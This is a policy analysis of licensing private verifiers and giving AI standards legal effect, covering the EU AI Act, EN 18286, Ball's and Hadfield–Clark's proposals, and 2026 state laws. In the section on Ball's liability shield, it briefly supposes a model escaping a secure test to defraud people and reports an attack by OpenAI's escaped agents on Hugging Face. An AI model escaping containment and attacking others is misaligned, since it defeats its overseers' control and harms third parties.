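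Legal force makes private governance bodies harder for companies to ignore, but it also gives those bodies coercive power. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that independent verifiers need licences, access to companies' systems, authority to compel disclosure and power to suspend certificates. The scheme doesn't work without these powers, and they make it dependent on a fairly robust enforcement apparatus. Stout concludes that such a system reorganises state oversight around new intermediaries rather than replacing it. Ball's framework supports that reading, since it calls the public commission that licenses private regulators "the source of all authority" vested in them.

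How much state power a private body gets can vary, though. A certificate that slightly helps a company in a lawsuit gives its issuer much less power than one the company needs before it may train a model. Most of the defenders' replies amount to ways of limiting how much state power these bodies get.

### How far the defenders' replies work

Many defenders stress that developers can choose whether to take part. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Ball adds that an opt-in scheme would have to compete with existing law, so companies could judge which served them better.

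How free that choice is depends on the alternative. Ball portrays liability for customers' misuse as so unpredictable that one bad court ruling could set the American AI industry back by months. Leicht replies that if developers have to avoid liability almost no matter what, keeping it in place becomes a "quasi-coercive" way to push them into private governance. Ball's own account of liability therefore makes it harder for him to present joining as a free choice. Joining also offers most to companies that fear lawsuits. Leicht sees little in the scheme to hold a developer that believes it is about to release a world-changing system, because such a developer may care little about future lawsuits and stay out.

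Agreeing to join a scheme also doesn't mean agreeing to arbitrary treatment inside it. A developer might build its business around a legal shield for three years and then lose it overnight because the certifier changed its mind. The developer chose to join, but it still deserves notice and an explanation. And some proposals remove the choice. AI Frontiers reports that the FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, so the argument that developers opted in doesn't apply to that bill.

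Competition between private bodies can protect developers from an unreasonable one. The Foundation for American Innovation, defending the FRONTIER Act, argues that verifiers will acquire track records and that no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or more expensive than its rivals. This is a good reply to fears of private tyranny if developers can switch verifiers, but they may have few to choose from. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows officials to approve at most five, and Leicht warns that strict security requirements for verifiers would keep out newcomers and in effect let the government choose which ones survive.

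Competition does less for the public than for developers. Developers want speed and low prices from a verifier, while the public would probably prefer thoroughness. Ball sees the danger that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Under his framework, if the public commission revokes a negligent regulator's licence, every developer that regulator certified loses legal protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax regulators, but it also punishes a careful company because its regulator failed to control another one. Ball calls the instrument blunt. It is also hard to reconcile with his premise that power should be predictable, unless careful companies have time to move to another regulator before they lose protection.

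Narrow public oversight is the most promising reply, but what matters is which part of the job remains public. Ball's commission would check whether applicants were technically able to do the work, investigate misconduct and withdraw licences, and it would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would write the safety standards, at least until lawmakers had enough data to set targets. They would thus decide in practice how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the problem a "democratic deficit", since relying on industry for standards takes choices about values away from publicly accountable people. In their version, governments set the objectives and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a regulator might oversee.)

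The Hadfield and Clark version handles the dilemma better. Elected governments would answer for the goal and for any force used to achieve it, while private bodies would stay free to choose the methods, where their expertise is most useful and mistakes are easiest to correct. This version still needs public staff who can tell whether a regulator is meeting the goal. If government loses those skills, as Leicht fears, officials will not know when to use their power to remove a bad regulator.

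Once private verdicts have legal force, the best reason to use private bodies is that they know more or learn faster, rather than that they are harmless. Whether they know more has to be shown case by case.

### Safeguards for each grade of compulsion

If the absence of coercive power justifies freedom, a private body should have less freedom as more state power backs its decisions. The table applies this principle to the five ways of using a certificate, from an optional label to a legal requirement. This principle is an inference from the argument, and neither Ball nor his critics propose it in this form.

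Notice, reasons and appeals mainly protect the developer. Published rules also help outsiders see when a certifier lowers its standards. Removing a failed body mainly protects the public, since a developer with a lenient certifier has no reason to complain. Two exceptions apply throughout. Certifiers can keep individual test questions secret. A public official facing an urgent danger can act before giving full reasons, as long as the reasons follow quickly and the order expires unless someone renews it.

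| Grade of compulsion | Notice of changes | Reasons | Appeal | Published rules | Removal of the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional label | The certifier dates each version of its rules | Optional | Optional, since the developer can walk away | Enough for buyers to know what the mark means | Buyers stop trusting the mark |
| Market demand | Time for certificate holders to adapt, and more time if there are few rival certifiers | A short written explanation to the developer | A second look by someone who didn't make the decision | All requirements and fees | Insurers and customers switch to another body |
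| Legal shield | A fixed period before an existing shield lapses, except for fraud or serious danger | Written reasons, which injured people can also obtain | An independent reviewer for the developer, and a court in which injured people can challenge the certificate | All requirements and a summary of each result | A public licensor withdraws the licence and gives careful developers time to move |
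| Government purchasing | Conditions stated before companies bid, with no surprise changes during a contract | Written reasons to a company that loses business over the certificate | A challenge before an official or court independent of the buyer | All conditions, with any classified parts open to cleared reviewers | The government stops accepting the certificate and rechecks what it bought |
| Legal requirement | Public notice and comment before a rule takes effect | Full written reasons for every refusal | A court that can suspend or overturn the decision | Every rule that can lead to a penalty or a ban | A public official can dismiss the body and has staff ready to take over its work |

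## Private standards given legal effect

A state can give legal effect to a private document without giving any power to the people who wrote it. Once a legislature, regulator or court relies on a standards committee's text, a developer that departs from it may lose a lawsuit or access to a market. The influence the committee gains depends on how the law refers to its standard.

### Six links between a standard and the law

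Suppose a private committee publishes a standard in 2026 that requires developers to test each new model against 50 simulated computer networks. In 2027 the committee decides that 50 is too few and publishes a new edition that requires 80.

A legislature could copy the 2026 text into a statute. The number in the law would then stay at 50 until legislators amended it, and voters would know that the legislators were responsible for it.

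A statute that incorporates a standard by reference requires developers to follow the standard without copying its text into the law. If the statute names the 2026 edition, the law again stays at 50. If it names "the latest edition", 80 becomes binding on the day the committee publishes it, so a private committee can change the law without any official reviewing the number.

Under a presumption of conformity, a statute sets a broad goal, such as adequate testing for cyber misuse, and treats a developer that follows a private standard as having met the goal until someone shows otherwise. The developer may use another method but must then prove that it is adequate. Officials usually list the edition of the standard that carries the presumption, so a new edition doesn't carry it until they list that edition.

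A duty to consider accepted practice requires the developer to look at the standard and explain how the developer uses it. The developer can stay at 50 if it can defend that choice.

A standard can also matter in court when no official has adopted it. After a cyberattack, the victim might sue the developer and point out that the developer ran 50 tests when the published standard required 80. The court would treat the standard as evidence of what reasonable care involved and decide how much weight to give it.

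In orchestration, a government steers a private body by persuading it, funding it or bringing its members together, but gives its standard no legal effect. In *European standardization in flux* (Journal of Standardisation, June 2026), Hennessy and Mügge distinguish orchestration from delegation by the source of the body's authority. A government can take back authority it delegated, whereas an orchestrator, working with a body that already had its authority, can only make cooperation more or less attractive.

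| Link | What the law requires in 2027 | Who can change that | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text copied into law | 50 tests | The legislature | The legislature |
| Reference to a dated edition | 50 tests | The legislature, by naming a new edition | The legislature |
| Reference to the latest edition | 80 tests | The committee | The legislature for choosing the link, but no official chose the number |
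| Presumption of conformity | Adequate testing, which 50 tests are presumed to be | The committee writes a new edition and officials decide whether to list it | The committee for the content, officials for the listing |
| Duty to consider | A reasoned explanation | The legislature can change the duty, and the committee can change what developers must consider | The developer for its choice |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Reasonable care | Courts, case by case | The developer for its conduct, the court for its ruling |
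| Orchestration | Nothing | Nobody needs to, though the committee can change its own standard | The committee for the standard, officials for their influence |

A reference to the latest edition comes closest to delegation, because the committee makes law with no further public decision. With a presumption, officials can recognise one document and reject the next. (Licensing a verifier is different again, since the state then approves an organisation instead of a text.)

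### From request to presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 relies mainly on the presumption of conformity. It sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but the Act gives no figure. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that legislation contains the "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical details. EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985.

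The Commission begins by formally requesting standards. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies must accept a request before work starts, so officials negotiate its terms with them beforehand.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, with more than 1,000 participating experts. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and outsiders can comment on drafts during a public enquiry. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. They cannot vote and, according to the Commission, do no drafting. They explain the law to the experts and warn them about problems that would prevent a standard from being approved.

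The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, was unsuitable for the Act's duty to run a quality management system. Hennessy and Mügge explain that the ISO standard deals with operational risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can manage its operational risks well while its software treats job applicants unfairly. The committee therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, although adopting the ISO standard could have saved time. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act.

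A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains legal effect only after the Commission assesses whether it properly covers the legal requirements and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission normally uses outside consultants for the assessment, but chose to use its own staff for AI standards. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October.

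Citation triggers the presumption in Article 40 of the Act, but only for the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its 2025 request. A provider that fully follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its hiring software is accurate and secure. Providers can also ignore a standard, but this may limit how they can have their products assessed. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, makers of some biometric systems may assess their own products only if they apply the relevant standards. Otherwise, they must use an outside assessor.

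CEN and CENELEC are responsible for a standard's technical content, and the Commission is responsible for its citation. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. EU case law since *Meroni* (1958) limits how much discretion institutions may delegate to outside bodies, which gives the Commission a legal reason to keep that final decision.

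### Common specifications and the code of practice

Article 41 of the 2024 text allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which are technical rules that public officials write and that carry the same presumption. The Commission can do this if the standards bodies reject its request, miss the deadline, depart from what it asked for or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, but only when the Official Journal contains no suitable standard and none is expected within a reasonable time. A provider that does not follow common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

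For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the EU has so far used a code of practice instead. Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate such codes. Independent experts led the drafting of the first one, about 1,000 participants commented, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

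Drafting the code took only about nine months, partly because a small group of experts wrote it and did not need a committee's consensus. They also faced a deadline, since the Commission could have imposed common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

The code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to demonstrate it another way. The Commission could still find that a signatory broke the law, but this would be awkward if the company had followed the code exactly, since the Commission endorsed it.

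The code also has to be interpreted. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* examined one commitment, on who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The code divides this responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets these terms as a lawyer would interpret a statute, from their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and turns them into a checklist. Officials can now influence what the code requires of companies that joined voluntarily, without reopening the text.

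### How the standards came late

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards, then the extended deadline of August 2025. The EU responded by postponing the legal duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, partly because the standards were delayed and partly because national authorities and assessment arrangements were set up late. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

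Forty-one months passed between the Commission's request and the first citation. The standards bodies adopted EN 18286 in July and the Commission cited it in October, so official approval accounts for only about three of those months. The Commission also contributed to the earlier delay by making its request before legislators had settled the Act, so the experts began drafting while the Act's text was still changing. As of October 2026, the European Parliament's briefing listed the other high-risk standards as still in development.

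The Commission did not use the public fallback, common specifications, although the missed deadlines met one of the conditions in Article 41. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any and might issue guidance instead, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. One likely reason is the amount of work. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together, but writing replacements would take far more people. A fallback that nobody is ready to use puts little pressure on a late committee, and the delay means that people whom high-risk systems might harm have to wait longer for the law's protection.

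Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies fill gaps in standards themselves. If no standard defines an acceptable rate of false fraud accusations, a provider writes its own definition, and a court that later hears a complaint may have little else to judge it by. The article's example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The article says that no published standard existed to force a correction. But a standard would have helped only if someone outside the authority had measured the errors against it and had been able to make officials act on the findings.

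Public rule-makers leave gaps as well. The same article describes American guidelines from 1978 on how employers should show that a hiring test doesn't discriminate. Federal agencies wrote them for paper-and-pencil tests, and neither the agencies nor Congress has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Employers who use AI to hire are working out the details themselves, much like European providers without a standard.

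### How the Commission steers the committee

Once CEN and CENELEC accept a request, the Commission has no formal power to dictate a standard's technical content. Hennessy and Mügge studied how it exerts influence anyway. They examined more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people off the record, so readers can't check everything they report.

The strongest means of control are legal. A 2012 EU regulation makes CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI the only bodies that may write harmonised standards. The EU can change that law, and did so in 2022 after the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes, particularly in ETSI, than the bodies representing everyone else. Only delegates of national standards bodies may now take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The Commission also gave ETSI a secondary role in AI. It can also refuse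 to cite a finished standard, in which case companies could still follow the standard voluntarily but would gain no presumption of conformity from doing so.

Softer methods of influence include money, meetings and ideas. The Commission and a group of neighbouring countries help to fund all three bodies. Their contribution to ETSI fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody publicly explained the cut, so it is not evidence of punishment, but the risk of losing half a grant gives a body reason to stay on good terms with its funders. The Commission also runs a forum where governments, companies and civil society discuss standards policy. An expert group it convened promoted the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the idea later appeared in ISO's work.

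ISO and IEC are harder for the EU to influence because they don't depend on its recognition. The EU can require European committees to involve consumer groups and trade unions, but it can't require this of international committees, some of which have rejected applications from European groups representing workers, small businesses and environmental interests. Since European committees often build on international drafts, groups with guaranteed access to the European committees may join the work after others have made some of the main choices.

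The most disputed intervention came in October 2025, when CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional package of measures to finish the work by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts. Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented and argue that, if Commission pressure caused it, public officials came close to taking over a private body's authority. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay. This is evidence that the Commission applied pressure, but not that it chose the measures.

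Hennessy and Mügge worry that such interference could damage trust in European standards. The interference also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a standard. A Commission official who attends as an observer has no vote, but the Commission will later decide whether the standard gets legal effect, so experts have good reason to follow her suggestions. If the result is bad, the Commission can blame the committee that wrote the standard, and the committee can blame the Commission's advice.

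### When a private standard becomes part of EU law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice limit how far the Commission can treat harmonised standards as somebody else's work.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began when floors cracked at a Dublin youth centre because the crushed stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder repaired the damage and sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, whose contract required stone that met the Irish version of a European standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret that standard, since a private body had written it.

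The court said that it could interpret harmonised standards. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, because the standard then determines whether a product benefits from a legal presumption. The court stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting and that EU legislation sets the requirements. Judges can therefore decide what a disputed clause means, even if the committee that wrote it disagrees.

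The court also held that the presumption did not settle whether the stone was fit for its purpose under Irish sales law. The case concerned a law on construction products, but by the same reasoning, an AI provider might satisfy a regulator by following a cited standard and still lose to a customer who sues over a defective product.

In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the US and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the nickel that metal objects release. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold copyright and sell their documents. A lower EU court agreed in 2021. In March 2024, as Euronews (2024) reported, the Court of Justice overturned that decision and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to be able to read the law, including the parts that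 private bodies write. The ruling required the Commission to release these documents on request, but it did not abolish copyright in standards or allow anyone to republish them.

The Commission reads the 2024 ruling as covering only standards that the Official Journal has cited, because earlier drafts have no legal effect. Citizens therefore get free access only after the chance to change the text has passed. The minutes and experts' contributions also stay closed. People can sometimes buy a draft. DIN (2026), the German standards body, listed the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, which is a trivial sum for a software company but would add up for a charity that wanted to follow dozens of drafts.

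Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this problem to the European Ombudsman in 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

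### American practice

The United States often incorporates private standards into regulations by reference. A 1995 statute requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Federal rules limit each reference to the edition that officials have approved. A private committee therefore can't change a federal regulation by revising its standard, but the regulation can end up citing an outdated edition.

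In workplace safety, for example, Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970 and gave it two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual public consultation. The agency quickly built a large rulebook this way. It took its rule on flammable liquids from a 1969 private fire code, and decades later the rule was still based on that edition, although the publisher had revised the code many times.

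Public.Resource.Org has also fought over access in America, where a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that it could post on its website, free of charge, standards that had been incorporated into law. The court held that this was fair use, an exception to copyright. Unlike the European ruling, which gives people a right to obtain a standard from a public institution, the American ruling protects a non-profit that already has a copy and shares it.

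State AI laws give standards legal effect in other ways. A 2025 California statute requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and accepted industry practice into their safety frameworks. Developers must consider these standards but can choose their own methods. A Texas law of the same year gives a legal defence to some companies that discover their own violations through internal review, if they substantially comply with the latest version of a NIST risk framework or another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the latest version, NIST can change the terms of the defence by revising its framework, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

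American courts also decide for themselves how much weight to give an industry's customs. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio broadcasts had forecast. The tugs had no working radios, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. An AI standard that companies keep deliberately weak would therefore be an unreliable defense in a negligence case, unless a legislature had given it a stronger legal effect. But courts act only after harm has occurred, and one ruling rarely gives engineers a complete test plan.

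### Expertise, speed and the seats on the committee

Private committees can draw on people who build and test AI systems, which most legislatures can't. This is a central part of Mueller and Yoo's case for standards, though they admit that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. They also expect standards to adapt faster than regulation, and use the AI Act as a leading example of traditional regulation. But the slowest part of the Act's high-risk regime has been the part that legislators left to private committees, which complicates the comparison.

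The legal effect may explain some of the delay, because companies have much more reason to fight over a standard that will bring a presumption of conformity across the EU than over a voluntary one they can ignore if they dislike it. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, well before EN 18286, but their committee did not have to satisfy a European statute about fundamental rights.

Critics and officials describe the membership of JTC 21 differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counted civil society at 9% of members, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Both could be right, because the second figure combines four groups and "independent" experts may have paying clients. The Commission says it has no official statistics and that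 the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

Headcounts are an imperfect measure of influence, because national bodies take the formal decisions and an expert whose employer pays her to attend every meeting can shape a text more than several volunteers who come occasionally. The EU tries to offset this advantage by funding groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. It gives the consumer group, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. A small-business group leads the working group that produced EN 18286. These arrangements give outsiders a real role, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported that most experts identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation.

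Better representation would still leave some questions that engineering can't answer. A fraud detector that catches more cheats will usually accuse more innocent people, and somebody has to decide how many false accusations are acceptable. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting the law and leave no room for arbitrary choices. A committee can't easily do both when the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Picking a maximum error rate is a political decision, and a committee that instead tells each provider to choose a suitable rate lets companies make that decision about their own products.

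The Commission could avoid this by separating goals from methods, as Hadfield and Clark propose for licensed regulators. It would consult the public, state in its request the highest error rate allowed for each use, and let the committee decide how to measure that rate.

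## Licensing private bodies to oversee AI developers

A government can also license a private organisation to oversee AI developers and let it write and revise its own technical rules. Hadfield and Clark proposed this in April 2023 under the name "regulatory markets". Three American states passed laws on the subject in 2026, but unlike the original proposal, none requires developers to use a licensed overseer.

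### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark designed the scheme to address two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislators and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules for AI. Governments had tried to make up for this by relying on voluntary codes and industry standards. Hadfield and Clark cite a count of 634 programmes by 2019 that set expectations for AI which governments could not directly enforce. This reliance on industry created the democratic deficit, because voters can't remove the committees that write the standards.

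Regulatory markets divide oversight between government and private regulators. Suppose banks use AI to spot fraud. Elected officials would choose an outcome, perhaps a maximum share of fraudulent payments that a bank may let through. A private regulator would have to show that its methods achieve that outcome to get a licence. Each bank would then have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and public officials would make rules to keep the regulators honest and competing.

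A private regulator could set requirements, inspect banks and penalise violations, much as a public agency does. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would push it to invent better tools. For example, it might require banks to let its software regularly sample their transactions and check how their AI was performing. Hadfield and Clark regard such technology as essential and doubt that the public sector will build it. A successful regulator could also seek licences in other countries and adapt its service to each government's goals.

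This design suits fraud, which happens so often that officials can soon see which regulators keep it down. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such evidence. Suppose the developers under a careful regulator have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and those under a lax regulator have a 1% chance. Over ten years, the careful regulator has about a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one about a 90% chance. Officials would learn very little from a decade without a disaster about which kind of regulator they had licensed. They would have to judge it by its tests and procedures, which takes much of the technical knowledge that governments are assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances. Their examples come mostly from areas with plenty of data, such as banking, hiring and road accidents.

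### Ball's voluntary version

Ball published his variant in April 2025. It keeps the licences and the competition but lets developers decide whether to take part:

1. A legislature sets up a public commission, which licenses private bodies to write and apply safety standards.
2. A developer may opt in by choosing one of those bodies.
3. The private body certifies the developer if it meets a heightened standard of care, and audits it every year.
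4. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The commission oversees the private bodies and can revoke a licence. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

The protection leaves a developer liable for its own accidents. Ball thinks OpenAI, for example, could and probably should be liable if one of its models escaped from a secure test and started defrauding people. Under his scheme, if OpenAI had been certified, Hugging Face could still have sued it over the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's escaped agents, but a hospital whose attackers had used an OpenAI model could not have. The protection doesn't affect civil rights or consumer protection law either. If a legislature wanted the private bodies to deal with algorithmic bias too, Ball proposes that it also protect developers from lawsuits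 over bias.

AI Frontiers reports that Fathom turned private governance into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* borrows from both designs. A government consults the public and sets safety goals. Licensed bodies called independent verification organizations, or IVOs, work out the technical criteria and check the models of companies that volunteer. A model that passes earns a seal of approval, and a state can add legal protection to strengthen the incentive. The model keeps the seal only while it meets the criteria, and an IVO that loses its independence from industry loses its licence.

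| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the goals? | Government | The private bodies, until lawmakers know enough to set targets | Government, after consulting the public |
| Why would a developer join? | The law requires it | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | A seal, plus any legal protection a state adds |
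| How can a developer leave? | It can change regulators but must have one | It can go back to ordinary liability | It can give up the seal |

Whether oversight is compulsory affects how strict the private bodies can be. If every developer has to buy oversight, a strict body risks losing customers only to laxer bodies. In a voluntary scheme, developers may also decide to go without certification because occasional lawsuits would cost them less. Each extra test makes certification more expensive, so a voluntary scheme can be strict only if it offers a large reward. This helps explain why Ball proposes so much legal protection.

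At least one leading developer, Anthropic, now favours compulsory testing. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, quotes the company's earlier and later positions. In 2024 Anthropic wanted industry, government and academia to work out third-party testing by trial and error. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold. The federal FRONTIER Act, with its compulsory verifiers, is also closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than to Ball's, while the states have kept to voluntary schemes.

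### Virginia and Connecticut

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) began in January as a full scheme for the state's information technology agency to license IVOs. An applicant would have had to propose an acceptable level, a method of measurement and a target for each risk it wanted to cover. The agency would have licensed it only for the risks that its plan handled adequately, so an IVO might be licensed to verify protections against cyberattacks but not against chemical weapons. Members of an advisory council could not work for AI companies or own shares in them. Developers did not have to use an IVO, and the bill gave them no legal protection if they did.

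The bill's rules on losing a licence show how hard it is to hold a verifier responsible for outcomes. The agency had to revoke the licence if a verified model caused material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent. It could give the verifier a chance to fix the problem, but only if the public interest required it. An "acceptable" level of risk is usually above zero, so a verifier could keep its promise and still lose its licence. Suppose a verifier promises that each model has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such harm in a year, and it verifies 50 models. If every model is at that limit, there is about a 22% chance that at least one causes harm within five years.

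Virginia's legislators replaced the scheme with a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a legislative commission to examine whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, how other states check AI models, and what a framework for IVOs would cost. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether a state agency could run a licensing system. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026).

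Connecticut went further and created a pilot. Its legislators passed two versions in spring 2026, and the second replaced the first before it took effect. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs. The pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031.

The replacement weakened the department's control over the IVOs' standards, although an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) called it "substantially similar" to the original. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* dates to 27 May, required the department to sign an agreement with each IVO that set minimum standards for verifying and auditing models. Under the replacement, each IVO sets those standards itself. The department still reviews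 each application and can remove an IVO whose process proves ineffective or misleading.

Supporters have also overstated the state's role in setting goals. Fathom announced that the state sets outcome-based safety goals under the Connecticut framework, and Hadfield, whom it quoted, described the law similarly. Under the act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the application. Officials can reject a weak proposal, but the act sets no state target to compare it with. This brings back some of the democratic deficit that regulatory markets were meant to fix.

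The government's lack of technical expertise also remains a problem, since officials still have to tell good tests from bad ones. The department must do this "within available appropriations", so the act guarantees it no extra money. The act also gives the department work on data brokers and cannabis.

In Connecticut, a company can use an IVO's certificate as evidence when a private party sues it over personal injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a risk that the state approved the IVO to assess. The company can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. According to the legislature's analysis, it also can't rely on the certificate if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

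Fathom calls this evidentiary support a meaningful incentive, but it looks modest because American courts often let defendants show that they followed industry standards anyway. State approval might make a certificate more persuasive to a jury, but the act doesn't require the jury to give it any particular weight. An earlier draft of the legislation, which the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) also analysed, had a separate safe harbour programme that would have given AI users who followed approved guidelines some protection under the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws. The pilot's certificates give no such protection.

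When a verified model causes harm, Connecticut's act is more lenient toward the IVO than Virginia's original bill. The department may revoke the IVO's approval on that ground only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods or standards. But the act doesn't settle what happens to certificates an IVO issued before it lost approval. Under Ball's framework, every developer the IVO had verified loses protection at once. In Connecticut, a court might have to decide whether a company can still show the jury such a certificate.

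The pilot may also produce too little evidence before the department must evaluate it, by 31 December 2028. That is only 15 months after it starts, and few lawsuits over verified models will have reached a verdict by then. The evaluation must propose ways for Connecticut and other states to recognise each other's schemes, where that would be useful. Fathom compares this to driving licences and expects it to create a national standard. Mutual recognition would save companies from repeating the same tests in several states, but a state with lenient licensing could then lower the standard for all the others.

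### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 became law in 2026, after legislators removed the liability shield it once contained. According to the official history in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state Senate accepted the Assembly's final amendments by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. AI Frontiers had prematurely described the bill as having failed along with the shield.

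CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the versions of the bill, which began as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records. Legislators then replaced the whole text with a plan for the attorney general to approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which would certify AI models. Certification would have been an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage: a developer could have defeated the claim by proving that its model was certified at the time. This defence was broader than Ball's safe harbour in that it was not limited to misuse by other people.

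The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later versions dropped the presumption too. By June 2026 the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to publish two sets of standards, one setting the minimum needed to comply with California law and the other identifying systems that substantially exceeded it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Fathom sponsored this version, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. The bill no longer protected developers from lawsuits, so they had little to gain from it.

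The final law has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what qualifications they need and when they can lose the title. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

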